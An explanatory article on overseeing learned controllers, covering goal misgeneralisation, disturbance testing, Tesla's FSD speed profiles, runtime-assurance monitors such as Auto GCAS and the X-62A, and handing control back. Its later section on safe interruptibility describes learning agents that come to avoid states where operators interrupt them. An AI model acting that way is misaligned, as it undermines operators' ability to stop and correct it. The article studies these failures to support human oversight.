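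The alternative was to include a penalty for each violation in the reward, but Luo and colleagues found it very hard to get specific penalty values. A manager usually knows how warm the water may get but not how many kilowatt-hours an extra degree is worth.

For three months at each site, the learned system and Trane's ordinary controller ran the plant on alternate days. The researchers compared hours with similar weather and cooling demand, and left out the two hours after each switch. The learned system used 9 per cent less energy at a university campus and 13 per cent less at a mixed-use commercial building. It stayed within the limits on measurements about as well as the ordinary controller, which also broke some of them.

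A more recent system has its temperature limits in the reward. Zhan, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Center Cooling System Optimization Using Offline Reinforcement Learning*, trained a policy from a commercial data centre's past records, without a simulator. In a server room with 11 air-cooling units, such a policy sets 11 fan speeds and 11 water valves. The main terms of the reward are

−β₁ × Σ(fan speed)³ − β₂ × Σ ln(1 + exp(T − limit))

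where T is the temperature at each sensor in the aisles that supply the servers with cold air, and β₁ and β₂ are fixed weights. Two more terms penalise open valves and warm air leaving the units. Fan power grows with the cube of fan speed, so slowing a fan by 10 per cent saves 27 per cent of its power. The temperature penalty for one sensor is about 0.007 at five degrees below the limit, 0.7 at the limit and 5 at five degrees above it.

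This policy has no target temperature. It can save energy by letting the room warm up until the temperature penalty outweighs the saving. In 2,000 hours of experiments in the working data centre, it used 14 to 21 per cent less cooling energy without breaking any safety or operating limit.

That is a strong result for a policy whose limits are only penalties. But the inputs that Zhan and colleagues list don't include the limits or the weights, so an operator who wanted a cooler room would have to retrain the policy or add a separate check on its actions. A separate check may also be safer. *Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers* (2026) reviews work in which a policy first imitated existing control and a later step corrected its unsafe actions. This approach led to far fewer temperature violations than putting penalties in the reward, and still saved substantial power.

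Meta's *Simulator-based reinforcement learning for data center cooling optimization* (2024) describes a learned policy that sets only the airflow target, while the permitted ranges stay fixed at 65 to 85°F and 13 to 80 per cent humidity. An operator who distrusts the policy has to replace only the airflow target. In one pilot region, the policy cut supply-fan energy use by 20 per cent and water use by 4 per cent.

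Restricting which actuators a policy controls can also make it worse at holding its target. In the simulated liquid-cooling system of *LC-Opt* (2025), a policy that could not move the valves for individual groups of servers was worse than ordinary rule-based control at keeping temperatures between 20 and 40°C. Results improved when the policy also controlled the valves.

### Holding the wrong quantity

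A policy can score well throughout training and still hold an unintended quantity constant. Suppose an engineer rewards a drone for keeping an airspeed of 15 m/s but trains it only in still air, where airspeed and groundspeed are equal. A policy that holds groundspeed at 15 m/s would get a perfect score. With a 5 m/s tailwind, the drone would then fly at an airspeed of 10 m/s, and its wings would produce only 44 per cent as much lift as at 15 m/s for the same angle of attack.

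Researchers call this goal misgeneralisation. The policy still acts competently in new conditions, but towards the wrong goal. This differs from a capability failure, in which the policy no longer acts competently, and from a badly written reward, because the drone's reward was correct.

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, produced the effect in simple video games. In one, a character runs through a level full of obstacles and is rewarded only for reaching a coin. During training the coin was always at the right-hand end. When the researchers moved it to random places, the policy still avoided the obstacles but generally ran past the coin to the end of the level.

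Other games gave similar results:

- A policy trained to reach a yellow line in a maze had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line. It went to the gem in 89 per cent of 102 trials, so it had mostly learned the colour and not the shape.
- Another policy earned rewards for opening chests, each of which needed a key. It trained with twice as many chests as keys. With the proportions reversed, it collected all the keys before opening the last chest, although half of them were useless.

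More varied training helps. Placing the coin at random in just 2 per cent of the training levels greatly reduced the problem. An engineer could similarly include wind in some of the drone's training flights, but only if they anticipate that wind could be a problem.

Rare variations may not be enough if training maximises the average score. If only one flight in 1,000 has wind, learning to hold airspeed raises the average by at most a thousandth of the maximum score for one flight. Training may stop before it finds such a small gain. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) studies an alternative based on regret, the gap between a policy's score in a given situation and the best possible score there. Training tries to make the largest regret as small as possible, even if it occurs only on the rare windy flight.

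The same paper proves that goal misgeneralisation can occur when training approximately maximises the average score, but not when it approximately minimises the largest regret. In its experiments, policies trained on randomly generated grid worlds showed the problem, while policies trained with existing regret-based methods were more robust. Those methods did not always find the policy the theory requires, and a grid world is far simpler than an aircraft. The approach also can't help with situations the simulator can't produce.

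Improving a controller's other abilities can make a wrong goal more dangerous. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) points out that a policy that makes better predictions may plan more competently towards the wrong goal. A drone that responded better to gusts would hold its groundspeed more tightly, which would make its airspeed vary more.

### Testing by disturbance

Since nobody can read the held quantity from the network, a tester has to infer it from behaviour. The basic method is to disturb one quantity at a time and see which ones the controller restores:

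1. List the quantities that the controller might be holding.
2. Find a disturbance that separates them, such as wind for airspeed and groundspeed.
3. Work out what would happen if the controls stayed still.
4. Apply the disturbance and compare the result with that prediction.

If the drone suddenly meets a 5 m/s tailwind, its airspeed drops to 10 m/s while its groundspeed is still 15. What happens next depends on the controller:

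| What the controller holds | Final airspeed | Final groundspeed |
|---|---|---|
| Airspeed | 15 m/s | 20 m/s |
| Groundspeed | 10 m/s | 15 m/s |
| Nothing, with the controls fixed | About 15 m/s | About 20 m/s |

The last row shows why the third step is necessary. A stable aircraft tends to return to its trimmed airspeed by itself, so a recovery to 15 m/s doesn't prove that the controller corrected the speed. The tester also has to check whether the controls moved, and whether the speed returned faster than it would have without that movement.

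The test can also miss a quantity that the controller is holding. The DC-10's autothrottle in 1979 could not restore the airspeed because thrust was already at its limit. A cooling policy like that of Zhan and colleagues would barely respond to a change in temperature when the temperature is far below its limit, but would respond strongly near the limit. Slow systems need long tests. Luo and colleagues' chillers could not switch on and off more than once every two hours, so a 15-minute test might show no response.

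A learned policy may also hold different quantities in different conditions. An ordinary autopilot with underspeed protection does this too, but its designers know the threshold and can test on both sides of it. A learned policy may have a threshold that nobody knows about. Testing can show which quantity the policy holds in the conditions tested, but it can't rule out that the policy holds a different one in other conditions.

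Examining part of a network can give a wrong idea of what the policy will do, so its behaviour must also be observed. Langosco and colleagues found that the value function in the coin game gave its highest estimates near the wall at the end of the level, whether or not the coin was there. This suggested that the policy was heading for the wall. When they made the wall permeable, the policy ran through it and kept going right in all 114 trials, which showed that it had learned to move right rather than to reach the wall.

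Luo and colleagues tested their prediction networks before using them by changing one input at a time. For example, they changed the number of chillers from two to one and compared the predicted change in energy use with what engineers and past data suggested. Early versions predicted no change. The ordinary controller had nearly always chosen the same settings, so a network could predict energy use accurately from the other measurements alone. Standard accuracy scores had not revealed this flaw. The new tests became the main basis for deciding whether to deploy a model.

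The result of a test also depends on which sensor the tester reads. At one plant, the chillers' own sensors read 2°F higher than the main supply sensor, to which a 45°F limit applied, so the learned system set the chillers to 47°F. A tester who looked only at the chillers would have thought the system was breaking its limit. If a technician then corrected the chillers' sensors, the same setting could make the water 2°F too warm until the networks had learned from new data. Testers therefore need to repeat the test after maintenance as well as after each round of training.

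### Tesla's driving profiles

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised) steers, brakes and accelerates while the driver watches and stays responsible. The *Full Self-Driving (Supervised)* section of an older Tesla owner's manual describes Max Speed Offset, a setting that let the driver set the percentage by which the car could exceed the detected speed limit. An offset of 10 per cent allowed 55 km/h in a 50 km/h zone.

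Version 14 removed this control in October 2025. The release notes in TeslaOracle's *Tesla FSD v14 comes with the laziest speed profile named ‘Sloth’* (2025) explain that the scroll wheel on the steering wheel now selects a profile instead of a precise offset. The system works out the speed from the profile, the speed limit and the surrounding traffic. Tesla's newer manual defines five profiles:

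| Profile | Speed | Lane changes |
|---|---|---|
| Sloth (default) | Under the speed limit | Not specified |
| Chill | That of the slower lanes | Minimal |
| Standard | Normal, matching the flow of traffic | Not specified |
| Hurry | Faster | More frequent |
| Mad Max | Faster than Hurry | More frequent than Hurry |

The only number in these definitions is the speed limit. The Model 3 edition differs even on that, with Sloth driving "at or below" the limit. Choosing a profile is much like choosing one of five values of w. Each profile changes several things together, so a driver can't combine Standard's lane changes with a lower maximum speed.

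There is a reasonable case for profiles, since a fixed margin above the limit is a poor target when traffic is moving faster or slower. An owner who wants the old setting back accepts in Electrek (2026) that nobody wants a car doing exactly 50 while everyone else does 60. Benzinga's *Tesla Is Betting on Smarter FSD Rather Than User Overrides* (2026) reports that in August 2026 Tesla's head of AI, Ashok Elluswamy, called a maximum speed control an "anti-pattern". Software engineers use the term for a common solution that tends to cause more trouble than it solves. The Chinese technology site IT之家 reports that Tesla has no plans to restore the setting and is instead training the system to suit the preferences of the people in the car.

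The objection to letting a learned controller choose the speed is that drivers are responsible for a speed they cannot set. According to the release notes reproduced in Tessie's *Version 2025.32.8.20*, the driver is responsible for controlling the speed at all times. In the case described in TechRadar's *'I wasn’t driving. I had Autopilot on'*, Colorado police stopped a driver at 64 mph in a 45 mph zone. The driver blamed the system, and the police replied that drivers remain legally responsible. An Electrek writer got a speeding ticket after the car reached 78 km/h in a 50 km/h zone while in Standard mode.

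Software updates can also change how fast the car drives in a given profile. IT之家 reports that some owners find Standard too fast, while others have had Mad Max drive below the limit. Many switch the system off because of its speed, which works but is a crude way to correct an excess of 10 km/h.

Tesla could keep the profiles and bring back the maximum speed setting. A maximum is a limit, not a target, so the car could still drive below it when traffic is slower. Elluswamy's objection would be stronger if the limit simply reduced the speed the network had chosen. If the network starts to overtake a lorry doing 90 km/h with a planned speed of 120, but the limit holds the car to 110, passing takes 50% longer. Tesla should therefore train the network with the limit as an input, so that it can decide not to overtake. Tesla offered a maximum speed setting before version 14, which suggests that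 this is feasible.

Regulators have so far concentrated on whether the cars obey traffic law. The US road safety agency, NHTSA, opened an investigation of FSD in October 2025 after reports of cars running red lights and driving on the wrong side of the road. By December, the investigation covered 2.9 million vehicles and 62 complaints. *Tesla granted more time in US investigation into its self-driving tech* (Ott) reports that Tesla had until 23 February 2026 to answer the agency's questions. On 9 October 2026, NHTSA (2026) opened a review of a petition alleging that Tesla's driverless Robotaxis exceed school-zone speed limits. The agency has not yet decided whether to grant the petition, which covers an estimated 1,000 vehicles and does not concern the profiles in customers' cars.

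Teslarati's *Tesla faces Full Self-Driving pushback in EU over ‘speeding’* reports that Sweden's transport administration went further, urging the EU to refuse approval until Tesla disables FSD's ability to exceed the speed limit. The request came before a committee meeting on 30 June 2026, when five European countries had already approved the system. Restoring the old offset would still let drivers choose to speed, so it would not meet this demand. A hard limit would work only if the car read the speed limit correctly, and the driver would need a quick way to override a wrong reading.

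## Taking over from a learned controller

An operator can easily switch off a learned controller, but something else must then control the machine, and the learned controller may have to take over again later. Engineers often handle the first problem with runtime assurance, in which a simple monitor replaces a complex controller's commands near a safety limit. F-16 fighters have carried such a system since 2014 to stop them from flying into the ground. Since December 2022, learned controllers have also flown a modified F-16, with safety pilots on board who could disconnect them. Handing control back to a learned controller raises different problems, because its training may not have included the situation the person hands over.

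### A monitor and a backup

In runtime assurance, a complex controller performs the task and a simpler part of the system enforces the safety limits. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, point out that the complex controller can be a neural network, conventional software or a human pilot, because the simpler part does not depend on how the controller works.

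Suppose a neural network flies a small drone that can hover, and the drone must not cross a fence. The backup is a short program that brakes at 3 m/s² and then hovers. Ten times a second, the system does the following:

1. The network proposes a command.
2. The monitor calculates where the drone would be a tenth of a second later if it followed that command.
3. The monitor simulates the backup braking from there to a hover.
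4. If the drone would stop before the fence, the command goes through.
5. If not, a switch gives control to the backup. It can still stop in time, because the previous check succeeded.

At 15 m/s, the drone needs 15²/(2 × 3), or 37.5 metres, to stop. If it is 20 metres from the fence at that speed, it hasn't crossed it yet, but nothing can prevent it from doing so. The monitor therefore has to check whether the backup could still recover, not just which side of the fence the drone is on. *Certified Control* (2021) calls the states that pass this test the recovery region. An aeroplane can't stop in the air, so its backup has to end in something it can keep doing, such as circling at a safe height.

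As long as the monitor's model of the drone is right, the drone stays behind the fence whatever the network does, and engineers can retrain the network without verifying the safety part again. The guarantee fails if the model is wrong. For example, in a tailwind that cuts the braking to 2.5 m/s², the drone needs 45 metres to stop and could overshoot the fence by 7.5 metres. Designers can add a buffer for such errors, but the backup will then sometimes take over when it doesn't need to.

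This arrangement of two controllers and a switch is called the Simplex architecture. *A Component-Based Simplex Architecture for High-Assurance Cyber-Physical Systems* (2017) dates it to about 20 years earlier. Engineers usually certify the switching logic and the backup before the system enters service. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) showed that the backup doesn't need to be verified in advance if the monitor checks every recovery path the backup generates. When a new path fails the check, the system can follow the last one that passed. In one of the paper's case studies, neural networks controlled groups of F-16s and occasionally gave unsafe commands, but the checks still prevented collisions.

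The standards body ASTM adopted the Simplex approach for unmanned aircraft in its standard F3269. It allows several backups side by side, for instance one that avoids the ground and another that keeps the aircraft out of a no-fly zone. If the aircraft is about to break both limits, the system has to select which backup acts. One design that Hobbs and colleagues describe deals with the most critical danger first, as a pilot would, so the aircraft might enter the no-fly zone to avoid hitting the ground. Lambregts faced the same kind of choice with height and speed.

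### When the backup should let go

Once the backup has acted, the system needs a rule for when to return control to the learned controller. An unlatched design returns it as soon as the danger has passed, while a latched design waits for a separate condition, such as an operator's approval.

Whether the backup latches matters if the learned controller is holding the wrong quantity. The imaginary drone that learned to hold groundspeed flew at an airspeed of 10 m/s in a tailwind. If its monitor enforces a minimum airspeed of 12 m/s, an unlatched backup will speed the drone up and return control, and the policy will slow it down again. Control could switch back and forth for as long as the wind lasts. A latched backup would keep control until someone looked into the problem.

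Another kind of runtime assurance adjusts the policy's command without switching to a backup. It chooses the acceleration u that minimises

(u − u_policy)², subject to u + k(V − 12) ≥ 0

where u_policy is the acceleration the policy asked for, V is the airspeed in metres per second and k is a constant that the designer chooses. If k is 0.5 per second and the airspeed is 12.4 m/s, the drone can slow down by at most 0.2 m/s². The permitted deceleration shrinks to zero at 12 m/s, so the drone settles there smoothly.

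The later version of F3269 allows designs like this. They avoid abrupt changes but need more computation, and an operator may not notice that the policy is at its limit. The display should therefore show when the system is altering commands, just as an autopilot should show when thrust has saturated.

### Automatic pull-up on the F-16

The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) applies runtime assurance to a human pilot. In May 2016, a student pilot over Arizona passed out in a turn at nearly 9 g, and his F-16 went into a dive. His instructor, watching from another aircraft, radioed three times for him to recover. Around the third call, Auto GCAS rolled the wings level and pulled up. It completed the recovery less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

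Auto GCAS keeps predicting the path of that one manoeuvre, a roll to wings level followed by a 5 g pull. It compares the path with a digital map of the terrain and acts when the two meet, allowing for a buffer. Its trigger is therefore not a fixed height. For an F-16 at 200 m/s (about 390 knots) that takes two seconds to roll level and start pulling, the formula used earlier for pulling out of a dive gives these rough figures:

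| Dive angle | Height needed to recover | Pull-up is a nuisance above |
|---|---|---|
| 10° | 280 ft | 450 ft |
| 30° | 1,100 ft | 1,600 ft |
| 60° | 2,800 ft | 3,700 ft |

The last column comes from a 1995 study in which pilots flew towards the ground at various angles and speeds and started a recovery when they no longer felt comfortable waiting. The designers used the pilots' choices to set a limit of 1.5 seconds. An activation is not a nuisance if it comes less than 1.5 seconds before the last moment at which Auto GCAS could still miss the ground, because an alert pilot would already have pulled up.

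The requirements for Auto GCAS rank preventing collisions last, after doing no harm and not interfering with the pilot. Hobbs and colleagues say this order was critical to the system's acceptance. One pilot told researchers that a single false pull-up would probably make pilots turn the system off, and it would then save nobody. Auto GCAS must not act during a landing or refuelling, or when a system it depends on has failed. Boeing's original MCAS, by contrast, kept acting on readings from a faulty sensor.

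Pilots can interrupt an Auto GCAS pull-up, start one themselves or turn the system off. They can also select smaller buffers for low flying. Auto GCAS is therefore a soft limit, which a conscious pilot can override when there is a good reason to fly lower. It suits the main danger well because an unconscious pilot can't override it by mistake.

The Air Force Research Laboratory's tests ended in 2010 after 103 flights and 1,670 automatic pull-ups without a failure, according to Air Combat Command. The first F-16s received the system in September 2014, and Air & Space Forces Magazine reports that it saved two pilots within four months. By May 2016, it was on more than 600 F-16s and had saved four pilots. Defence Blog reproduces a later Lockheed Martin count of ten pilots and nine F-16s saved. The F-35 has had the system since 2019, according to the laboratory.

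These counts are better evidence than most claims about accidents prevented, because a diving aircraft with an unconscious pilot would almost certainly have crashed. They don't show how often the system has pulled up unnecessarily in service, which matters almost as much to whether pilots leave it on.

### Learned agents on the X-62A

On the X-62A, a modified F-16 that the US Air Force Test Pilot School uses for experiments, a person is ready to take over from a learned controller. DefenseScoop (2024) reports that learned agents flew the aircraft on 21 test flights between December 2022 and September 2023, under a programme run by DARPA, the US military's research agency. The flights ended with simulated dogfights against an F-16 flown by a person.

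The aircraft carried safety pilots who could disengage the agent. Kohler (2024) writes in *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning* that they never had to use the safety switch "during the dogfights". That is encouraging, but it covers only part of the programme, and Kohler gives no figure for the other flights. Even if no pilot had used the switch on any of the 21 flights, the true rate of use could plausibly have been as high as 13 per cent of flights, because that rate would still give a 5 per cent chance of seeing none in 21. The team also changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software during the programme, so the flights didn't all test the same system.

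An unused switch also doesn't mean the agent stayed in control throughout. The X-62A has what the AFRL calls a safety trip system, and a trip is normally an automatic disconnection at a preset limit. Kohler doesn't count those either. The laboratory says this system let engineers fly an agent, update it from the flight data and fly it again within hours. Such quick revision is the main practical advantage of runtime assurance, and it was useful here because the agents behaved somewhat differently in flight than in simulation (DARPA, 2023).

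In the dogfights, the two aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour. If that was their closing speed and they had been on a collision course, they would have met in a little over a second. No safety pilot could have noticed a mistake, diagnosed it and disconnected the agent in that time. At such moments, safety depended far more on the separation rules and automatic limits than on the switch.

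Later flights have kept a person on board:

| Date | Aircraft | What the agent did | What is known about override |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | X-62A | Dogfight manoeuvres with the Air Force secretary on board | Neither he nor the safety pilot touched the controls |
| April 2026 | X-62A | 27 intercepts of a live target in eight flights | Disengagements not reported |
| July 2026 | F-16 with the VENOM kit | First flight of the modified aircraft | Pilot switches between human and AI control |

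The first row comes from FlightGlobal. For the intercepts, the agent used an infrared sensor to find a T-38 jet. Lockheed Martin's *Skunk Works® Advances Sensor-Powered AI Fighter Intercept* (2026) reports the number of successful intercepts but not whether a pilot ever had to step in. D'Urso's *X-62 VISTA Conducts AI-Controlled Intercepts with IRST Pod* (2026) describes a parallel set of tests that month, called HAVE HOLIDAYS. According to EIN Presswire's *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades*, these included safety rules to keep an autonomous aircraft within limits set by its users.

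VENOM adds an AI interface to a standard F-16 without changing the jet's core software. D'Urso (2026) reports in *DARPA and USAF Fly F-16 with VENOM Autonomy Modification* that the pilot flips a switch to change between human and AI control. DARPA plans to use the wider programme for fights between several aircraft with incomplete information, where a pilot will find it harder to judge whether the agent is making a mistake. The Air Force should publish how often pilots and automatic trips disconnect the agents, and why, because this would be more useful than another count of successful intercepts.

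### Handing control back

A policy trained in simulation learns mostly from the situations that its own actions lead to. If it never banks beyond 30 degrees, it gets little training at 60. A pilot who takes over to avoid another aircraft may bank to 60 degrees, slow down and then hand control back. The aircraft is then in a state the policy hasn't trained on, possibly close to a stall, and the policy's first few commands may take it further from the states covered in training.

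Engineers can reduce this risk by starting some training runs in awkward states, including ones in which human pilots have left the aircraft. They can also block re-engagement until the aircraft is back within the tested range. The monitor should apply the same check before ending a backup manoeuvre, because a state can be safe for the backup but outside the policy's tested range. These checks may stop the system from engaging when a pilot urgently needs help, so the backup should be available even when the policy isn't.

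The policy may also undo the operator's correction, as an autopilot does after a supervisory override. A goal-conditioned policy will return to its old target unless the operator enters a new one before handing back control. If the target exists only in the training reward, taking over changes the aircraft's behavior temporarily but leaves the policy's target unchanged.

Some policies bring a further problem because they have an internal memory. They carry numbers forward from one moment to the next, so their commands depend on past as well as present measurements. DARPA's X-62A programme flew one of these, a liquid time-constant network, according to *Training Environment for High Performance Reinforcement Learning* (2025).

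Suppose a drone has no airspeed sensor, and its policy remembers an estimate of the wind. It is flying into a 5 m/s headwind when the operator takes over and turns it round. If the memory freezes during the takeover, the policy will still assume a headwind on re-engagement, although the drone now has a 5 m/s tailwind. Its estimate of the airspeed is 10 m/s too high, so it slows down. If the memory corrects itself with a time constant of 20 seconds, the error after t seconds is

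10 × e^(−t/20) m/s

and takes 46 seconds to fall to 1 m/s. A drone that should fly at 15 m/s would probably stall long before then.

Conventional autopilots have a simple version of this problem in their integrals. Engineers solve it with bumpless transfer, because they know what the stored number means and can calculate the right starting value. They usually can't do this with a network's memory, so they have two main alternatives:

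- Reset the memory to the value it had at the start of each training run. This removes the old wind estimate, but the policy then has to build a new one, perhaps in the middle of a turn.
- Keep the network running while the person flies. Its memory stays current, provided the network receives the commands that the person actually gave. If it assumes that the aircraft followed its own commands, it may misread the aircraft's response as wind or a fault.

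Keeping the network running seems better when the sensors are working, but resetting it seems better if bad sensor data caused the takeover. Either way, testers should interrupt the policy at random moments in simulation, leave the aircraft in different states, and check what happens in the first minute after re-engagement. A test that ends when the pilot disconnects the policy would miss any problems that appear after it is re-engaged.

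### Learning from interruptions

Most learned controllers stop learning before anyone uses them. One that keeps learning may treat interruptions as part of its task. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) gives the example of a robot that earns 0.6 for sorting boxes in a warehouse and 1 for carrying a box in from outside. It rains half the time, and when it does, an operator has to shut the robot down and carry it indoors. This lowers the average reward for an outdoor trip to 0.5, so the robot learns to stay inside, although its owners would rather have the outdoor boxes.

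Whether this happens depends on the learning rule. Both of the common rules in their paper train a value function, Q. After each step, they move its estimate for the action just taken towards a new value:

- Q-learning uses r + γ × (the highest Q available in the next state).
- Sarsa uses r + γ × (the Q of the action actually taken in the next state).

In one of Orseau and Armstrong's examples, the discount factor γ is 0.5, and the agent can either stay in its current state and earn a reward of 0.9 on every step or move to a second state and earn 1 on every step. Without interruptions, staying is worth 0.9/(1 − 0.5) = 1.8 and moving is worth 1/(1 − 0.5) = 2. But in the second state, an operator may force the agent to take an action that earns nothing.

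Q-learning ignores the forced action when it updates its estimate for moving. The best next action is worth 2, so the new estimate is still 1 + 0.5 × 2 = 2. Sarsa uses the forced action, which is worth at most 1, so its new estimate is at most 1 + 0.5 × 1 = 1.5. If the operator interrupts half the time, Sarsa's estimate for moving averages no more than 1.75, which is less than the 1.8 for staying, so the agent learns to stay where nobody interrupts it. Orseau and Armstrong proved that Q-learning is free of this bias in the long run. Sarsa also avoids it if its update replaces the forced action with one drawn from the agent's own policy.

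The proof needs several assumptions:

- The number of states is finite, and the agent can get from any state to any other.
- Rewards have upper and lower limits, and the size of each correction shrinks at a suitable rate.
- The agent tries every action in every state infinitely often.
- The interruption works by replacing the agent's actions.
- Pressing the button doesn't always work. The probability that it does has to start below 1 and approach 1 only gradually.

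The last assumption is the hardest to accept in an aircraft. Under one schedule that satisfies the proof, the button could work 90 per cent of the time after 100 visits to a state and 99 per cent after 10,000. It sometimes fails so that the agent can explore states where people would otherwise always stop it. No pilot would accept a disconnect button that fails one time in ten, so this kind of learning belongs in a simulator, where ignoring the button harms no one.

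*AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017) points out that the result for Q-learning depends on overriding the agent's action rather than holding the agent in place. If a takeover looks like a change in the environment, such as the machine suddenly stopping for no reason, Q-learning can learn to avoid it too. Engineers who train on flight records should therefore label the pilot's commands as the actions taken, even if they update the policy only between flights, as engineers did on the X-62A. Orseau and Armstrong warn that deleting the interrupted periods instead is likely to introduce a bias of its own.

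Many learned controllers use policy gradients, which adjust the policy directly. *AI Safety Gridworlds* lists the basic form of this method, along with Sarsa, as not safely interruptible, though a simple modification can sometimes help. Orseau and Armstrong left open whether such a fix exists for all methods of this type. *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2017) extends the problem to several agents that learn at the same time.

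An unbiased agent may still be inconvenient. The warehouse robot acts as though nobody will interrupt it again, so it would keep going out in the rain and the operator would keep having to fetch it. Before a planned interruption, such as a nightly shutdown, operators would want the agent to finish or secure its work. Orseau and Armstrong suggest that this may need a completely different solution.

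### What the rules require

No aviation authority has yet brought into force a detailed rule on overriding learned controllers. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published a proposal on trustworthy AI, NPA 2025-07, on 10 November 2025, according to the Czech Civil Aviation Authority's *Uveřejnění EASA NPA 2025-07* (2025). The proposal covers systems that assist people or work in a team with them. Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation* reports that the proposal leaves reinforcement learning for a later extension, so it wouldn't yet cover a flight policy trained on rewards. EASA planned a second proposal for 2026 to apply the framework to particular parts of aviation.

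EASA wrote the proposal in response to the EU's AI Act. Article 14 of the Act requires designers of high-risk AI systems to make effective human oversight possible. Overseers must be able to disregard or reverse the system's output, and to halt the system in a safe state with a stop button or similar procedure. A stop button may be enough for a chiller or a hovering drone, but an aeroplane cannot stop safely in mid-air, so it needs a backup that can keep flying.

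The Act doesn't apply Article 14 to aircraft directly. It requires the EU to take the article into account when writing aviation rules, which is why EASA slides on ICAO's website list it beside the agency's own guidance. For high-risk systems the Act covers directly, most of these duties were originally set for August 2026. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amendment has moved them to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that already have their own safety laws.

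The FAA's 2024 roadmap for AI safety, which is not binding, distinguishes systems that have finished learning from those that continue to learn in service. That distinction is sensible given the problems with interruptions. The existing rule, section 25.1329, makes no exception for neural networks, so a learned autopilot in a new airliner would have to meet the same requirements on disconnection, mode display and override as any other.

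### Whether aviation practice transfers

Kohler quotes Bill Gray, the Test Pilot School's chief test pilot, as saying that every lesson from the X-62A applies to "every task you could give to an autonomous system". Hobbs and colleagues give a more specific reason to expect some transfer, which is that runtime assurance works without any knowledge of the complex controller, and engineers have already used it in cars, walking robots and spacecraft.

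The lessons probably don't transfer as widely as Gray claims. An airliner's autopilot has a finite list of modes, so a manual can explain each one and a model checker can search their combinations. A learned policy has no such list, and a display can't name a mode that its designers never defined. Runtime assurance solves part of this problem, because the display can at least show whether the policy or the backup is in control, but it can't show what the policy's actions are meant to achieve.

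Operators outside aviation also have less training. Pilots trusted Auto GCAS partly because its roll and pull was the recovery they had learned, and they had trained on the system before using it. A driver may get only release notes after a software update. Even trained flight crews pushed against autopilots they didn't understand, so a design that requires the operator to understand the policy is unlikely to work for the general public.

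Both sides of the argument usually underestimate how much the time available for an override varies. The pilots of most of the stalled aircraft had minutes, Spain's grid operator had 24 seconds, and the X-62A's safety pilots sometimes had about one second. When only seconds are available, human override contributes little, but an automatic backup can still work. Lack of time is therefore a reason to copy Auto GCAS rather than dismiss aviation's experience.

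The most serious obstacle is writing down the limits. Auto GCAS has one simple limit, which is not to hit the terrain on its map. *Certified Control* treats a monitor as trustworthy only if its check is enough to ensure safety. For a car in traffic, the check would have to cover pedestrians, cyclists and other drivers, and the monitor would have to recognise them reliably. Listing the limits was difficult even at Luo and colleagues' chiller plants. Aviation's methods should transfer best to machines like chillers and drones, which have measurable limits and a safe way to stop. A car that brakes to a halt on a busy motorway can cause a crash.
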